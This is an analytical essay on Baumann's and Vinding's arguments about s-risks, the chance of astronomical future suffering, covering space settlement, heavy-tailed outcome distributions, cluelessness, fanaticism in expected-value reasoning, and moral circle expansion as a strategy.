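Baumann thinks suffering could reach an astronomical scale because people may settle other planets and may learn to make artificial minds cheaply. Bostrom's corresponding figures are 10³⁴ life-years for biological humans and 10⁶⁰ with artificial minds. A billion people living on Earth for a billion years would total 10¹⁸ life-years, so even the lower figure is ten thousand trillion times as large.

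Vinding cites these figures when he says that space could contain more than ten million times as much suffering as Earth ever could. They are estimates of how much life the universe could support, but people might settle only a few planets or none. The estimates also don't include what proportion of that life would be miserable.

Even if only a tiny proportion of future life were miserable, the future could contain more suffering than the past. If one in every billion of Bostrom's 10³⁴ life-years were miserable, there would be 10²⁵ years of misery, while all the humans who have ever lived have had fewer than 10¹³ years of life in total. The comparison is less clear if insects can suffer. If 10¹⁹ insects have been alive at any one time for the past 100 million years, they have lived 10²⁷ years in total, so a reader who thinks insect lives contain a lot of suffering might not be sure that the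 future in this example would be worse than the past.

### Why the authors take the probability seriously

Vinding says that astronomical suffering requires only that people settle space on a large scale and care too little about suffering when they do. He finds neither condition far-fetched, since serious projects to settle Mars already exist and people now show little concern for the suffering of most sentient beings.

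These two conditions are not quite enough, because someone must also find it useful or enjoyable to do things that cause suffering. Settlers who don't care about suffering will still cause none if nothing they use can feel. For example, an indifferent settler on Mars looking for the cheapest protein might grow beans rather than raise chickens. Settling space may not be necessary either, as Baumann notes that even a civilisation that stayed on Earth could contain vast numbers of sentient beings.

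Both authors also argue that s-risks could come about in many separate ways. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* points out that even if digital minds turned out to be impossible, people could still exploit animals on an industrial scale or live under a cruel and permanent tyranny. Suppose there are ten independent routes, each with a 0.5 per cent chance of happening. The chance of avoiding all ten is 0.995¹⁰, or about 95.1 per cent. The chance that at least one happens is about 4.9 per cent, almost ten times the chance of any single route.

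The real routes are probably not independent, because most require advanced technology and many require a powerful group that doesn't care about its victims. In the table, each route's overall chance stays at 0.5 per cent, and only the connection between the routes changes.

| How the ten routes are connected | Chance of at least one | Chance of two or more |
|---|---|---|
| They are independent | 4.9% | 0.1% |
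| All need a shared condition with a 10% chance, and each then has a 5% chance | 4.0% | 0.9% |
| All need a shared condition with a 1% chance, and each then has a 50% chance | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Either all ten happen or none does | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Shared causes make it less likely that at least one s-risk happens, but if one does, others are more likely to happen too. An average of 0.05 routes come true in every row, so if the suffering from each route adds up, the expected suffering is also the same in every row. If the disasters make one another worse, shared causes increase the expected suffering. *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction* suggests that the conditions behind s-risks probably interact in this way, and that the worst outcomes are likely where several of these conditions coincide.

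Even many routes can add up to a small probability if each is unlikely enough. Ten independent routes with a chance of one in a billion each give a total of only about one in 100 million. Dividing one route into several doesn't raise the total, because chicken farms in space and pig farms in space are both part of the probability of farms in space. The argument needs at least a few routes that are plausible by themselves, and both authors turn to history for these.

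Vinding points to genocides and factory farming. In the Center for Reducing Suffering's introduction to s-risks, Baumann argues that factory farming needed only technology and indifference, not malice. He thinks people could easily treat artificial minds the same way. Such minds might be profitable to create and very hard to empathise with, and we have no reliable way to tell whether they can feel.

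Factory farming is good evidence that ordinary people will tolerate enormous suffering when it saves them money and happens out of sight, but weaker evidence that they will keep doing so for thousands of years. Baumann calls humanity's record with new technology mixed and mentions that meat grown from cells could make animal farms obsolete. People have also turned against cruelties that were once profitable, such as the slave trade.

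Baumann hopes that technology will make suffering easier to avoid, but he notes in the FAQ that this offers no protection against people who want to cause harm. He also distinguishes the proportion of suffering from the amount. If the proportion of miserable beings fell from one in ten to one in a thousand while the population grew a million times larger, there would be 10,000 times as many miserable beings as before.

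### Where does one in a thousand come from?

According to Rozas, Baumann puts the probability of s-risks at no lower than one in a thousand. This figure is best understood as a judgement about a cautious minimum, not a calculation from the routes or the precedents. Baumann's earlier essays argue only that it is hard to be confident that the probability is negligible, and the Center accepts that nobody can calculate it precisely.

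A reader can reach the same figure by giving a 10 per cent chance to each of three steps: people settle space on a large scale, they remain indifferent to suffering, and their indifference leads to suffering on an astronomical scale. With only a 1 per cent chance for each, the result would be one in a million. Baumann would probably give the first step better odds than 10 per cent, since he expects technology to keep advancing and thinks a 19 per cent estimate of extinction risk is too high. But he leaves open how interested people will be in settling space.

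Estimates of how likely these futures are also depend on how the problem is framed. Someone who thinks of many conditions that must all hold will multiply small numbers and get a tiny probability, while someone who thinks of many routes to the same outcome will add them up and get a larger one. Althaus and Gloor warn that people underestimate the chance that at least one of several things will happen. People also tend to find a detailed story more convincing than a vague one, even though each added detail makes it less likely to be true, so they may overestimate a vivid scenario.

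Neither author claims that astronomical suffering is the most likely future. Baumann says that people can be concerned about s-risks and also think that a future free of suffering is quite possible.

### Would settling space lead to endless war?

Vinding's gloomiest evidence about space comes from the political scientist Daniel Deudney (*Dark Skies*, 2020) and the writer Émile Torres. Both expect settling space to lead to constant insecurity and conflict. Their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent views would be, because Torres wrote in "Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space" (*Nautilus*, 2018) that Deudney's then-forthcoming book had inspired the argument.

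Philosophical Disquisitions' *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) sets out Torres's reasoning. The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought that people without a government would fight over resources, out of fear and for reputation, until a powerful state stopped them. Torres argues that no state could keep the peace between the stars. Settlers on different planets would develop into different species with different emotions and ways of thinking. They would live too far apart to share institutions or even communicate reliably, and their weapons might be so powerful that the threat of retaliation would no longer deter attacks.

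Some scholars believe that countries on Earth can keep the peace without a world government because democracies, or trading partners, tend not to fight one another. Torres replies that colonies in space might not be democratic or trade with one another. Bostrom had argued that every second of delay in settling space wastes an enormous number of possible good lives, but Torres concludes that the longer we delay, the better.

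If every step of the argument is right, we could not rule out a catastrophic war in space, but this doesn't make one likely. Philosophical Disquisitions suggests that distance might even prevent war. Unlike people who stay on a crowded Earth, colonies 200 light years apart would not compete for the same resources and would have little reason to care what the others were doing.

Ćirković (2018), in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, adds that attackers would have to send everything they needed across interstellar space, while the defenders would already be at home. Anyone who wanted resources could go to one of the billions of undefended stars instead. He also calculates that tearing the Milky Way apart would take at least ten million years and more energy than converting 3,000 Sun-like stars entirely into energy would release. This is a good reason not to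 worry about weapons that destroy galaxies, although a much smaller weapon could still ruin a planet.

These replies make war between distant colonies seem unlikely, but they give little reason to worry less about other s-risks. The distance that protects a colony from invasion would also protect a cruel government from outsiders who wanted to stop it. And with enough colonies, even rare cruelty would probably happen somewhere. If each of a million colonies had a one in 100,000 chance of running simulations full of suffering minds, we should expect ten to do it.

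Torres also warns that someone, somewhere, would run such simulations. Ćirković objects that this ignores their benefits, which he says would counterbalance the suffering "even on the most suffering-averse moral theories". He is wrong, since both negative utilitarianism and Vinding's principle of sympathy rule out such counterbalancing.

War could also reduce total suffering by killing everyone who might otherwise suffer. Deudney thinks that expanding into space would make human extinction more likely, and Vinding answers that it could do so and still increase expected suffering. Suppose settling space raised the chance of extinction from 10 to 40 per cent, but a surviving civilisation would contain 1,000 units of suffering instead of 1. Expected suffering would rise from 0.9 to 600. Almost all the increase comes from the size of the civilisation, so Vinding can oppose expansion even if Deudney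 and Torres are wrong about war. Their prediction matters more to people who mainly want humanity to survive.

### Could alien suffering be a reason to expand?

Ćirković also objects that Torres overlooks aliens. If humans stay at home, another species may settle the same stars, and there is no guarantee that it would cause less suffering. If Torres were right that settlers always end up at war, Earth would also be an easy target for them. Vinding makes a similar point when he warns that if humanity disappeared, another civilisation might replace it.

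Someone who wants to prevent s-risks could go further and argue that humans should expand into space to help. If animals on other planets are starving, or if an alien civilisation has filled its part of the galaxy with machines that suffer, people who never leave Earth will not help them. Any harm that humans caused on the way might be small by comparison. This argument is compatible with Baumann's typology, because he counts existing natural suffering as an s-risk in the sense that we might fail to do what we could to reduce it.

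But the argument works only if there is a lot of suffering within our reach and settlers would relieve more than they caused. Baumann takes the absence of any sign of aliens as evidence that such suffering is not common. Humans have also done very little so far to help wild animals on Earth, so it would be surprising if they travelled to other planets to help animals there. If settlers are mostly indifferent, sending more of them would add to the suffering whether or not aliens exist.

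Even someone who accepts the argument has little reason to hurry. Waiting a thousand years for people to become more compassionate would use only a millionth of the next billion years, while settlers who left too early might spread their indifference to places where nobody could correct it.

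## Why concentrate on the worst cases?

People and animals are certainly suffering now, while astronomical suffering may have only a one in a thousand chance of happening. Baumann's argument for concentrating on it anyway starts with how many beings may live in the future. He told Sentientism that even a small chance of a vast population makes the expected number enormous. If a future with 10²⁴ beings has only a 1 per cent chance of happening, the expected number is still 10²², a thousand times the 10¹⁹ insects that may be alive now.

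Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley use similar premises in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* to defend strong longtermism, the view that in many situations the most important feature of our actions is their effect on the long-run future. Baumann made a more modest claim in his 2020 essay, calling further work on s-risks valuable but not "orders of magnitude more valuable than other work".

Someone who accepts all this could still work on ordinary bad futures instead of the worst ones. Baumann compares three possible futures. In the first, better technology and morals have ended severe suffering. In the second, factory farms remain and nobody does much for wild animals, so there is about as much suffering as now. In the third, an s-risk has come true. If the third future contains a million times as much suffering as the present, then lowering its probability by one in a million, in favour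 of the second, prevents about as much expected suffering as turning a future like the present into a painless one for certain.

Vinding applies this reasoning to David Pearce's proposal to use genetic engineering to abolish suffering throughout the living world. He agrees that minds without suffering seem possible, and describes Jo Cameron, a retired Scottish schoolteacher with rare mutations who feels no physical pain and says she has never been anxious or depressed. But he argues that making a very bad future significantly less likely would do much more good in expectation than ending suffering on Earth a century sooner.

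### How much suffering is in the worst one per cent?

These comparisons assume that the worst futures are much worse than the others and not too improbable. In *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?*, Baumann tries to make this assumption precise by asking what share of expected suffering comes from, say, the worst 1 per cent of outcomes. The share is large if the distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that rare extreme cases make up much of the total.

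He considers several standard distributions. A log-normal distribution arises when many independent factors multiply one another, and sigma (σ) measures how widely the results spread. In a Pareto distribution with an index of 1.1, the chance of exceeding a given amount of suffering falls by slightly more than half each time the amount doubles. In a log-normal distribution, the worst 1 per cent of cases contain a share of the total suffering equal to Φ(σ − 2.326), where Φ(*x*) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. In a Pareto distribution with index α, the share is 0.01^(1 − 1/α).

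| Distribution | Suffering at which the worst 1% begins | Share of expected suffering in the worst 1% | Break-even effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-normal, σ = 0.5 | 3 times the median | 3% | 28 times |
| Log-normal, σ = 1 | 10 times the median | 9% | 10 times |
| Log-normal, σ = 2 | 105 times the median | 37% | 1.7 times |
| Pareto, index 1.1 | 35 times the median | 66% | 0.5 times |

The last column compares two projects, one that reduces suffering only in the worst 1 per cent of futures and one that reduces it only in the other 99 per cent. With a sigma of 0.5, the project aimed at the worst cases must remove 28 times as large a percentage of the suffering it targets to do as much good as the other. Under the Pareto distribution, it needs to remove only half as large a percentage. Baumann makes the same point more generally, saying that we have as much reason to look for futures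 we can change as for futures that contain a lot of suffering.

The answer also depends on how we measure concentration. Baumann suggests several tests, including whether the worst 1 per cent accounts for more than half the suffering, and whether the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality, is at least 0.75. The log-normal distribution with a sigma of 2 and the Pareto distribution both pass the Gini test, with coefficients of 0.84 and 0.83, but only the Pareto distribution passes the 1 per cent test.

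### What shape does the future have?

Baumann looks for clues in other kinds of harm. War casualties seem to follow a Pareto distribution, and researchers often use heavy-tailed distributions for natural disasters. In *The Long Tail of Disaster*, Downey finds that among the 100 or so costliest disasters, the cost falls by about half each time the rank doubles, so the fourth-costliest did about a quarter as much damage as the costliest. If this held exactly, the top ten would account for 56 per cent of the damage done by the top 100. Baumann finds it less obvious that the worst crimes do most of the harm caused by crime, and police forces spend a lot on murders without ignoring thefts.

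Researchers can measure the tail for wars because there have been many wars, but they have no such record for s-risks. Baumann suggests treating future suffering as the product of many independent factors, such as how much groups cooperate and which values are powerful. That would give a log-normal distribution but leave sigma, which determines its spread, unknown. If two such factors could each double or halve the suffering, sigma would be about 1. With eight, it would be about 2. If bad conditions tend to occur together rather than independently, the spread will be wider.

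He also warns that one kind of concentration doesn't help anyone decide what to do. If we don't know whether the universe is small or enormous, most expected suffering will lie in the enormous one, whatever people do. He therefore prefers to compare how much suffering we should expect from each possible state of the world at some later time. He thinks it unclear whether these amounts differ by more than a factor of a million, and offers this as a reason to doubt that future suffering is more concentrated than other harms.

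Yet a factor of a million is enough for the worst cases to dominate. If the middle 99 per cent of a log-normal distribution covers six orders of magnitude, sigma is about 2.7 and the worst 1 per cent of cases account for about 64 per cent of the suffering. If it covers three orders of magnitude, their share is 16 per cent. Nobody knows enough about the future to choose between these figures. Baumann concludes that a significant fraction of resources should go to the worst cases and the rest to other outcomes, which is sensible when the share could lie anywhere in this range.

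Longtermists who want to prevent extinction face a similar problem. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that concentrating only on existential risk would be justified if the likely futures split sharply into two groups by value, but that many actions can improve the long-term future in other ways.

Even a heavy tail would not by itself justify working on only one or two scenarios. In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *On fat-tailed distributions and s-risks*, Vinding notes that the richest 1 per cent of Americans owned 35 per cent of the country's wealth in 2007, about the share that a sigma of 2 gives to the worst futures. Those people number about three million and made their money in many industries. Word frequencies are even more unequal. In a standard collection of American English texts, 135 words make up half of the total, but 135 causes of suffering would still be too many for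 a narrow plan. He thinks actions that address many causes at once may therefore prevent more suffering than focusing on the few that look worst today.

The distribution may also have a tail on the other side if humans could prevent suffering caused by aliens. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *S-risk impact distribution is double-tailed* tentatively concludes that it is therefore safest to work mainly on making humanity's future better, rather than just larger or smaller.

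### Can anyone predict the effects?

*The Cluelessness Objection* describes a doctor who saved a pregnant woman's life many centuries ago. Saving her seemed clearly good, but she was an ancestor of Hitler. Small changes now may likewise have enormous effects later, so someone who tries to prevent an s-risk could make one more likely.

Baumann admits that the long-term future is hard to predict and that people who try to influence it get little feedback. In the Future of Life Institute's *Tobias Baumann on Artificial Sentience and Reducing the Risk of Astronomical Suffering*, he replied that the number of future beings could outweigh this difficulty if it is a million or a billion times the number alive now. This argument works if uncertainty only makes our influence smaller, but not if we cannot tell whether our influence is good or bad. An action with a 50.01 per cent chance of sparing a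 billion beings and a 49.99 per cent chance of harming a billion others spares 200,000 on balance, in expectation. If the two chances are equal, the expected gain is zero, however many beings there are.

He therefore also appeals to history. He says Enlightenment philosophers who wrote in favour of democracy and the rule of law could reasonably expect to do good, and they were right. But we choose such examples knowing how things turned out. And people who care about animals can't be sure that these philosophers reduced suffering overall. The freer, richer societies that followed the Enlightenment built factory farms, which Baumann notes would have been impossible on today's scale with medieval technology.

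Vinding (2022), in *Radical uncertainty about outcomes need not imply (similarly) radical uncertainty about strategies*, replies with an analogy to chess. Players cannot foresee how a game will develop, but they know not to lose pieces without good reason. Engineers and politicians also make useful plans for projects they cannot predict in detail. Similarly, he thinks people can expect a larger and more cooperative movement against suffering to help in many different futures.

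Vinding concedes that these examples have narrower aims than reducing the suffering of all sentient beings, but he says little about a more important difference, which is the lack of feedback. Chess players learned their rules of thumb from finished games, whereas nobody has watched a civilisation run to its end and then tried again. The analogy does show that we can choose a strategy without predicting every event, but not that we have already found a good one.

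In 2025, Anthony DiGiovanni argued that cluelessness about the long term would undermine the reasons for working on effective altruist causes. Vinding doubts that we are this clueless, but in his reply, *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness*, he considers what would follow if we were. He argues that a compassionate general would stop his soldiers from torturing people even if he knew nothing about the consequences centuries later. In an earlier essay, Vinding suggested giving some weight, perhaps 5 per cent, to the view that we should count only consequences we can realistically assess. If counting all consequences doesn't favour any option, even this small weight is enough to decide what we do.

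This is a good reason to keep helping others, but it weakens the case for s-risks. In one of Vinding's illustrative models, 99 per cent of the value we can influence lies within the next 700 years. In another, which allows for expansion into space, nearly all of it lies within 10,000 years. Someone who relied on the first model would have to ignore almost all the beings whose numbers make s-risks seem so important.

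### Will later generations undo the work?

Even if someone knows what would help, others may reverse it. Baumann's 2020 essay makes this worry more precise. A large future contains many possible victims, but also many people whose decisions affect the outcome. If 10²⁴ people shape the fate of 10²⁴ beings, each person's average share is a single being. The size of the future then cancels out, and a donor has no special reason to think about the future.

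He replies that we can influence later generations but they cannot influence us, and that everyone in a future interstellar civilisation would descend from the comparatively few people alive now. If today's eight billion people determined only a millionth of what happens to 10²⁴ beings, each person's share would still be equivalent to determining what happens to more than 100 million beings.

The size of the fraction depends on whether anything done now will last. A constitution that nobody can amend might shape a civilisation for as long as that civilisation exists, while later voters may repeal an ordinary law within ten years. Baumann accepts that later decisions will probably change most of what we can affect today, unless something locks it in. He suggests aiming to improve the state of civilisation one or two centuries from now, in the hope that the benefits will continue, or investing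 money until better opportunities arise. But investors must trust the people who will spend the money, and those people could change the plan.

Credit is also hard to divide. When the interviewer asked about the influence of George Washington and Jesus, Baumann noted that Jesus was probably just one preacher among many in his own time. Those who later spread his ideas may deserve part of the credit for what followed. Likewise, an early writer on s-risks might achieve nothing unless thousands of others take up the work, so we should not give the writer all the credit for what they achieve together.

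### Is the argument fanatical?

Rozas objects that expected value theory leads to fanaticism, which in this debate means letting a tiny probability of an enormous outcome override every more likely concern. Under the theory, preventing a bad enough s-risk becomes our top priority however small its probability, as long as it isn't zero.

Suppose one s-risk has a 0.001 chance of producing 10²⁴ victims, and another has a 10⁻²⁰ chance of producing 10⁴⁵. The expected numbers of victims are 10²¹ and 10²⁵. If we can reduce either risk by the same proportion, we should work on the far less likely one, because that prevents 10,000 times as many victims in expectation. Almost nobody would accept this advice, especially as people cannot tell a probability of 10⁻²⁰ from one of 10⁻³⁰.

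Rozas says that Baumann endorses fanaticism and overlooks the problem throughout the book. Baumann's other statements make it hard to call him a fanatic. In 2020 he wrote of a "fine line" between taking expected values seriously and being taken in by tiny probabilities, and he supported only a moderate focus on the worst cases. His publisher describes the book as concentrating on s-risks that are "both realistic and avoidable". In the interviews, he discussed Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises a reward so vast that even a minute chance of getting it seems to justify paying. He told Sentientism that he does not consider s-risks a case of this, because factory farming shows that a larger moral catastrophe is not far-fetched. He also told the Future of Life Institute that people should take speculative ideas seriously, but not too seriously,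 and that those helping wild animals now should carry on.

So Rozas is wrong about Baumann's attitude but right about the theory. Baumann needs a reason to act on a probability of 0.001 and ignore one of 10⁻²⁰, and multiplying probabilities by values does not provide one. His partial answer, which he credits to Vinding, is that betting on one very unlikely scenario means overlooking all the others, including those nobody has imagined. If work on the 10⁻²⁰ risk could make some equally unlikely disaster more probable, we have no clear reason to do it. This is a reason to distrust particular bets, but it would not help Baumann if we somehow knew the work had no such side effects.

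Beckstead and Thomas argue in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that a better theory is hard to find because every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has at least one of three unpalatable properties. Suppose we can spare 1,000 people from torture for certain. It seems better to accept a 1 per cent smaller chance of success in order to spare a million times as many. But if we repeat this trade about 4,600 times, the chance of sparing anyone falls below 10⁻²⁰. Someone who accepts every trade, and agrees that the last prospect is better than the first, is fanatical. Someone who refuses a trade is timid, because they give up an enormous gain to avoid a tiny loss of probability. The only other choice is to deny that a series of improvements must end in something better than what we started with.

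Baumann seems to prefer some timidity, and most people would probably agree. But it matters whether he ignores small probabilities of the s-risk itself or small probabilities of preventing it. An s-risk with a 0.001 chance of happening is realistic, but even if it would otherwise happen, a donor's chance of preventing it might be one in a billion. The chance that the donation makes the difference is then 10⁻¹². Someone who ignores probabilities that small must also ignore the donation, even though with 10²⁴ victims it would spare 10¹² of them in expectation. Baumann could reply that we should judge the whole movement, whose chance of success is much larger, as we do when we tell people that voting matters. He would then have to explain why we shouldn't judge a huge movement against the 10⁻²⁰ risk the same way. The best explanation is that no movement, however large, could have more than a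 10⁻²⁰ chance of making a difference to that risk.

Rozas suggests that people who reject fanaticism can work on risks that are more likely and less severe, which would still be s-risks under his broader definition.

Another kind of argument gives bad outcomes extra weight from the start. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes two reasons to do so. We might be unable to give exact probabilities and so decide as if they were unfavourable, or we might think that worse outcomes deserve more attention even when we know the probabilities. It prefers the second reason and shows that it can support giving the worst case more of our attention, but not all of it.

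One simple rule of this kind squares the chance of avoiding a catastrophe. If that chance is 99 per cent, its square is about 98 per cent, so the catastrophe counts as if it had a 2 per cent chance instead of 1 per cent. This would give people who weigh happiness and suffering equally a further reason to worry about s-risks. But it does not stop fanaticism, because the rule roughly doubles the weight of every small risk. The 10⁻²⁰ risk in the example would still seem 10,000 times as important as the more realistic one.

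### Is avoiding dystopia easier, and does anyone else do it?

Vinding argues that trying to avoid dystopia is likely to achieve more than trying to create utopia. Following Althaus and Gloor, he says that failure is generally much easier than success. There are many more ways to leave a Rubik's Cube unsolved than to solve it, and a good society similarly requires many things to go right at once.

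The comparison supports part of his claim, because we can build a utopia only by reaching one of a few good outcomes, but we avoid a dystopia by ending up anywhere else. Most ways of failing to build a utopia, however, lead to a mediocre world, because astronomical suffering also requires particular things to go wrong. If dystopia were as easy to reach as an unsolved cube, avoiding it would be very hard. A donor also cannot learn from counting outcomes how much extra effort would change the odds.

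One reviewer of Vinding's book asked who is trying to build a utopia, since most charities try to relieve some kind of suffering. The reviewer later partly withdrew the objection, accepting that effective altruist organisations, with the combined money and influence of a small country, may be doing so. The reviewer also asked why we don't already live in a dystopia if dystopias are so easy to create, and pointed to modern medicine and the spread of knowledge. In a later revision, the reviewer called this argument too bold and left open which way the world is heading. Present conditions are also weak evidence that dystopias are hard to create, because a caged hen would judge those conditions differently from a healthy human.

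Vinding also calls work on the future suffering of all sentient beings "highly neglected", in contrast to the large sums that people already spend on relieving human suffering. Baumann told Sentientism that he was "just a random guy on the internet" and had still managed to write the first book on s-risks. According to Rozas, Baumann argues in the book that pioneering work in such a neglected field is very likely to be effective. The first few researchers can often find important ideas that later ones would only refine. But people also neglect problems that nobody can solve, and Baumann acknowledges that others may have legitimate reasons for paying s-risks little attention. Such futures may be very unlikely, or we may be unable to do anything about them.

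The small number of researchers today may also make s-risks look more neglected than they are. If thousands of people will work on s-risks in the next century, some of today's research will only produce results sooner than they would have. Baumann answers that we need to make sure those people will care. Almost everyone would have reason to resist a future that was terrible for everyone, but if only animals or artificial minds suffered, resisting it might be left to the few people who care about them.

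## Can changing values and building a movement prevent such futures?

If too few people would object to the mistreatment of animals or artificial minds, an obvious remedy is to persuade more people to care. Rozas reports that in *Avoiding the Worst*, Baumann focuses more on this than on reforming political institutions, because he expects future people's values to be among the strongest influences on the far future.

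In *Arguments for and against moral advocacy* (2017), Baumann had already explained how he expects such work to succeed. Advocates persuade more people to hold a value, those people act on it, and their actions reduce suffering. Each step could fail. Advocates might provoke opponents who persuade even more people of the opposite value. People with better values might still do harm. Baumann's example is that many animal rights advocates support preserving wilderness, where animals suffer. Competition or an uncontrolled AI might also determine the future regardless of what humans value.

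### Widening the moral circle

Moral circle expansion means persuading people to give moral consideration to more kinds of beings, such as animals or sentient software. Vinding argues for it by examining the reasons people give for caring less about animals. If the reason is that animals cannot reason well or take responsibility, we have to explain why humans with the same limitations matter fully. If the reason is species alone, a racist could make the same argument about race. He concludes that only sentience counts. Humans make up less than 0.01 per cent of vertebrates, which is a smaller share than Norwegians make up of humanity, so a charity that helped only humans would be proportionally narrower than one that helped only Norwegians.

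Vinding thinks campaigners should aim mainly at laws and institutions rather than diets, because people resist a change less when it isn't about them personally. In a 2017 survey by the Sentience Institute, an American research group, almost half of respondents supported banning factory farming and slaughterhouses, and a second team got similar results in 2018. He also pointed to Switzerland, where campaigners had collected enough signatures to force a public vote on factory farming. Voters rejected the ban in September 2022 by about 63 per cent to 37. One defeat in one country does not prove the strategy wrong, but people can support a ban in a survey without having to pay the higher food prices it brings.

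In a 1996 American poll, 67 per cent agreed that an animal's right to live free of suffering is just as important as a person's. Vinding concludes from this that the main task is to bring people's behaviour into line with their existing beliefs. The result could also mean that people give kind answers to questions they have hardly thought about.

Vinding still thinks diet matters, mostly for its effect on the person eating. Psychologists have found that people tend to deny that the animals they eat have minds. By analogy, Vinding doubts that a Dutch person who regularly ate Germans would be a good board member for an organisation working for better treatment of Germans.

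Artificial minds may be harder to care about than pigs, since they might have no face and make no sound. Nobody knows whether people who learn to care about animals will extend that concern to machines. Vinding suggests that people might accept future minds more readily than animals, because doing so wouldn't threaten their eating habits. He recommends that advocates talk about animals that people can picture but argue that all suffering counts. In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Longtermism and animal advocacy* (2020), Baumann likewise prefers campaigning against speciesism (discrimination by species) to promoting veganism, since a society could stop eating animals and still ignore those in the wild.

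People may not have to care very much to prevent such futures. Most societies show little concern for farm animals, yet many require farmers to meet basic welfare standards and slaughterhouses to stun animals before killing them. Baumann thinks such measures prevent a large fraction of the suffering, and that a small minority who cared about artificial minds might win similar, inexpensive protections for them. But the minority would have to care about all sentient beings, because people who love dogs have done little for pigs. Much suffering can also remain after such reforms, and Baumann calls factory farming "still horrific".

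Wider moral concern could even increase suffering. Some people believe that factory farming benefits the animals because they would not otherwise exist, and many more believe that life in the wild is good overall. If such people came to care more about animals, they might want to create more of them, for example by taking wildlife to other planets. Vinding considers moral circle expansion one of the more promising options but, because of this risk, doubts that it should receive most of the available resources. Anthis and Paez are more confident, arguing in *Moral circle expansion* that people who want to protect future beings should make it a priority.

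### Why promote concern for suffering itself?

Vinding's first choice is to promote concern for suffering, and he takes his main reason from Tomasik. Suppose someone campaigns for years against climate change and then learns that a warmer world would contain less wild-animal suffering. By the campaigner's own standards, the work did harm. If the campaigner had instead persuaded people to care about extreme suffering, those people could change what they worked on after the discovery.

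Both authors prefer work of this kind because they distrust detailed predictions. Baumann says that influencing a particular technology requires a fairly specific account of how the future will unfold, and that such accounts are probably wrong. Suppose one project would remove 10 per cent of the suffering in a single scenario and another would remove 1 per cent in every scenario. The first is better only if its scenario contains more than a tenth of all expected suffering.

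Vinding and Baumann differ somewhat on how far to favor changing values over shaping particular technologies. Vinding argues that no single technology made factory farming possible, since it needed large farms, trucks and slaughterhouses. He argues that persuading people to act on their concern for animals would probably have worked better than targeting any one of these. In 2017 Baumann was undecided. He thought shaping a technology directly could achieve more than advocacy if someone found a safe and practical way to do it, but was also more likely to be wasted effort. He suggested combining the two by influencing the values of the people who build the technology.

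Greater concern for suffering would almost always help in itself, but spreading it takes campaigns, and these can attract people who act on it unwisely. Vinding complains that many of those who already focus on suffering have adopted "dangerously naive views", such as ones that neglect cooperation. He hopes that more careful writers who share their values can correct them, but a fast-growing movement could gain naive members faster than it can advise them.

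His suggested methods include philosophical argument, documentaries and compassion meditation. He sees the most potential in helping people act on values they already hold. About a third of respondents to the Future of Life Institute's survey favoured minimising suffering, but far fewer than a third of people work on it. He would also aim much of the effort at intellectual and elite audiences, since he expects future researchers and donors to come from them. He accepts that only evidence can show which methods work best.

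### Research, people and money

Concern about extreme suffering does little good if people don't know how to act on it. Baumann (2021), in *How can we reduce s-risks?*, suggests that the most important task may be capacity building, which means building up knowledge, people and resources now so that others can act better later. He warns against aiming only for the most supporters, because a movement also needs good ideas, useful contacts, healthy social norms and long-term stability.

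Vinding would ideally like every university to have a department for reducing suffering, with the standing physics has today. Until then, he wants researchers to study how institutions could come to prioritize reducing suffering, how s-risks might arise, and how people can discuss s-risks without accidentally making them more likely. He also includes more remote questions, such as what follows if the universe is infinite. He wants researchers to keep redirecting their work as they learn more, but warns that they can build one speculation on another, each seeming to confirm the last.

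People who are not researchers can fund research. Vinding explains the case for "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. If you choose a job at a bank over one at a charity, another applicant will probably do the charity job almost as well, while whoever would have taken the bank job would probably not have given the money away. But a seemingly small difference between charity applicants can matter a lot. In his example, one activist recruits six new activists a year and the next applicant would recruit only four, and the two extra recruits might be worth as much as a large donation.

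To show what a modest donor could achieve, Vinding cites a 2018 estimate by Animal Charity Evaluators that $1,000 given to its top recommended charities would spare more than 4,000 animals from life on a factory farm. He urges caution about the figure but adds that even if it is ten times too high, the donation would still spare 400 animals. The estimate reflects what evaluators believed in 2018 about particular charities, so it doesn't show what $1,000 would achieve today. Baumann thinks comparable estimates for the long term may be impossible, because nobody can predict how many animals there will be.

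Vinding thinks other donations would do more good in the long run. He recommends funding research and efforts to increase concern for all sentient beings, and names the Center on Long-Term Risk, his own Center for Reducing Suffering and Leighton's organisation as examples. He does not estimate what $1,000 would achieve at any of them. He discloses that Leighton is a friend and that the parent organisation of the Center on Long-Term Risk partly funded his book. He also follows Tomasik in arguing that the expected effects of different donations seldom differ by several orders of magnitude, because side effects and uncertainty make them more similar. So a donor who prefers the animal charity is not making an enormous mistake, even by Vinding's standards.

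Capacity is valuable only if somebody eventually uses it. If each generation only trained and funded the next, the movement could grow for centuries without preventing any suffering. Baumann told Sentientism that he understood why answers like research and community building might feel "a bit unsatisfactory", and he worried about people just discussing things online while nothing happened in the real world.

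### Could the advocates make things worse?

Baumann's main fear is a permanent backlash. If the public came to associate concern for animals or machines with one side of a bitter political fight, the other side might reject it for generations. Like Vinding, he also worries that severe conflict involving altruists could lead to s-risks. He therefore cares more about whether advocates eventually succeed than about how soon. On this view, it matters little whether a welfare reform passes in 2025 or 2030, unless passing it earlier also changes long-term attitudes.

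Rozas reports that in the book Baumann also worries that moral circle expansion could lead future people to adopt the wrong values. Rozas finds this worry controversial because expansion seems to him much less likely to backfire than to do a great deal of good.

Rozas is probably right about the odds, but the severity of the failures matters too. Suppose promoting wider moral concern has a 20 per cent chance of preventing 10 units of suffering and a 1 per cent chance of starting a conflict that adds 300. Success is 20 times as likely as failure, yet on average the work adds one unit of suffering. These numbers are invented, and with a milder conflict the work would prevent much more suffering than it caused. Baumann concludes only that advocates should be careful, which Rozas could accept without changing his mind about the odds.

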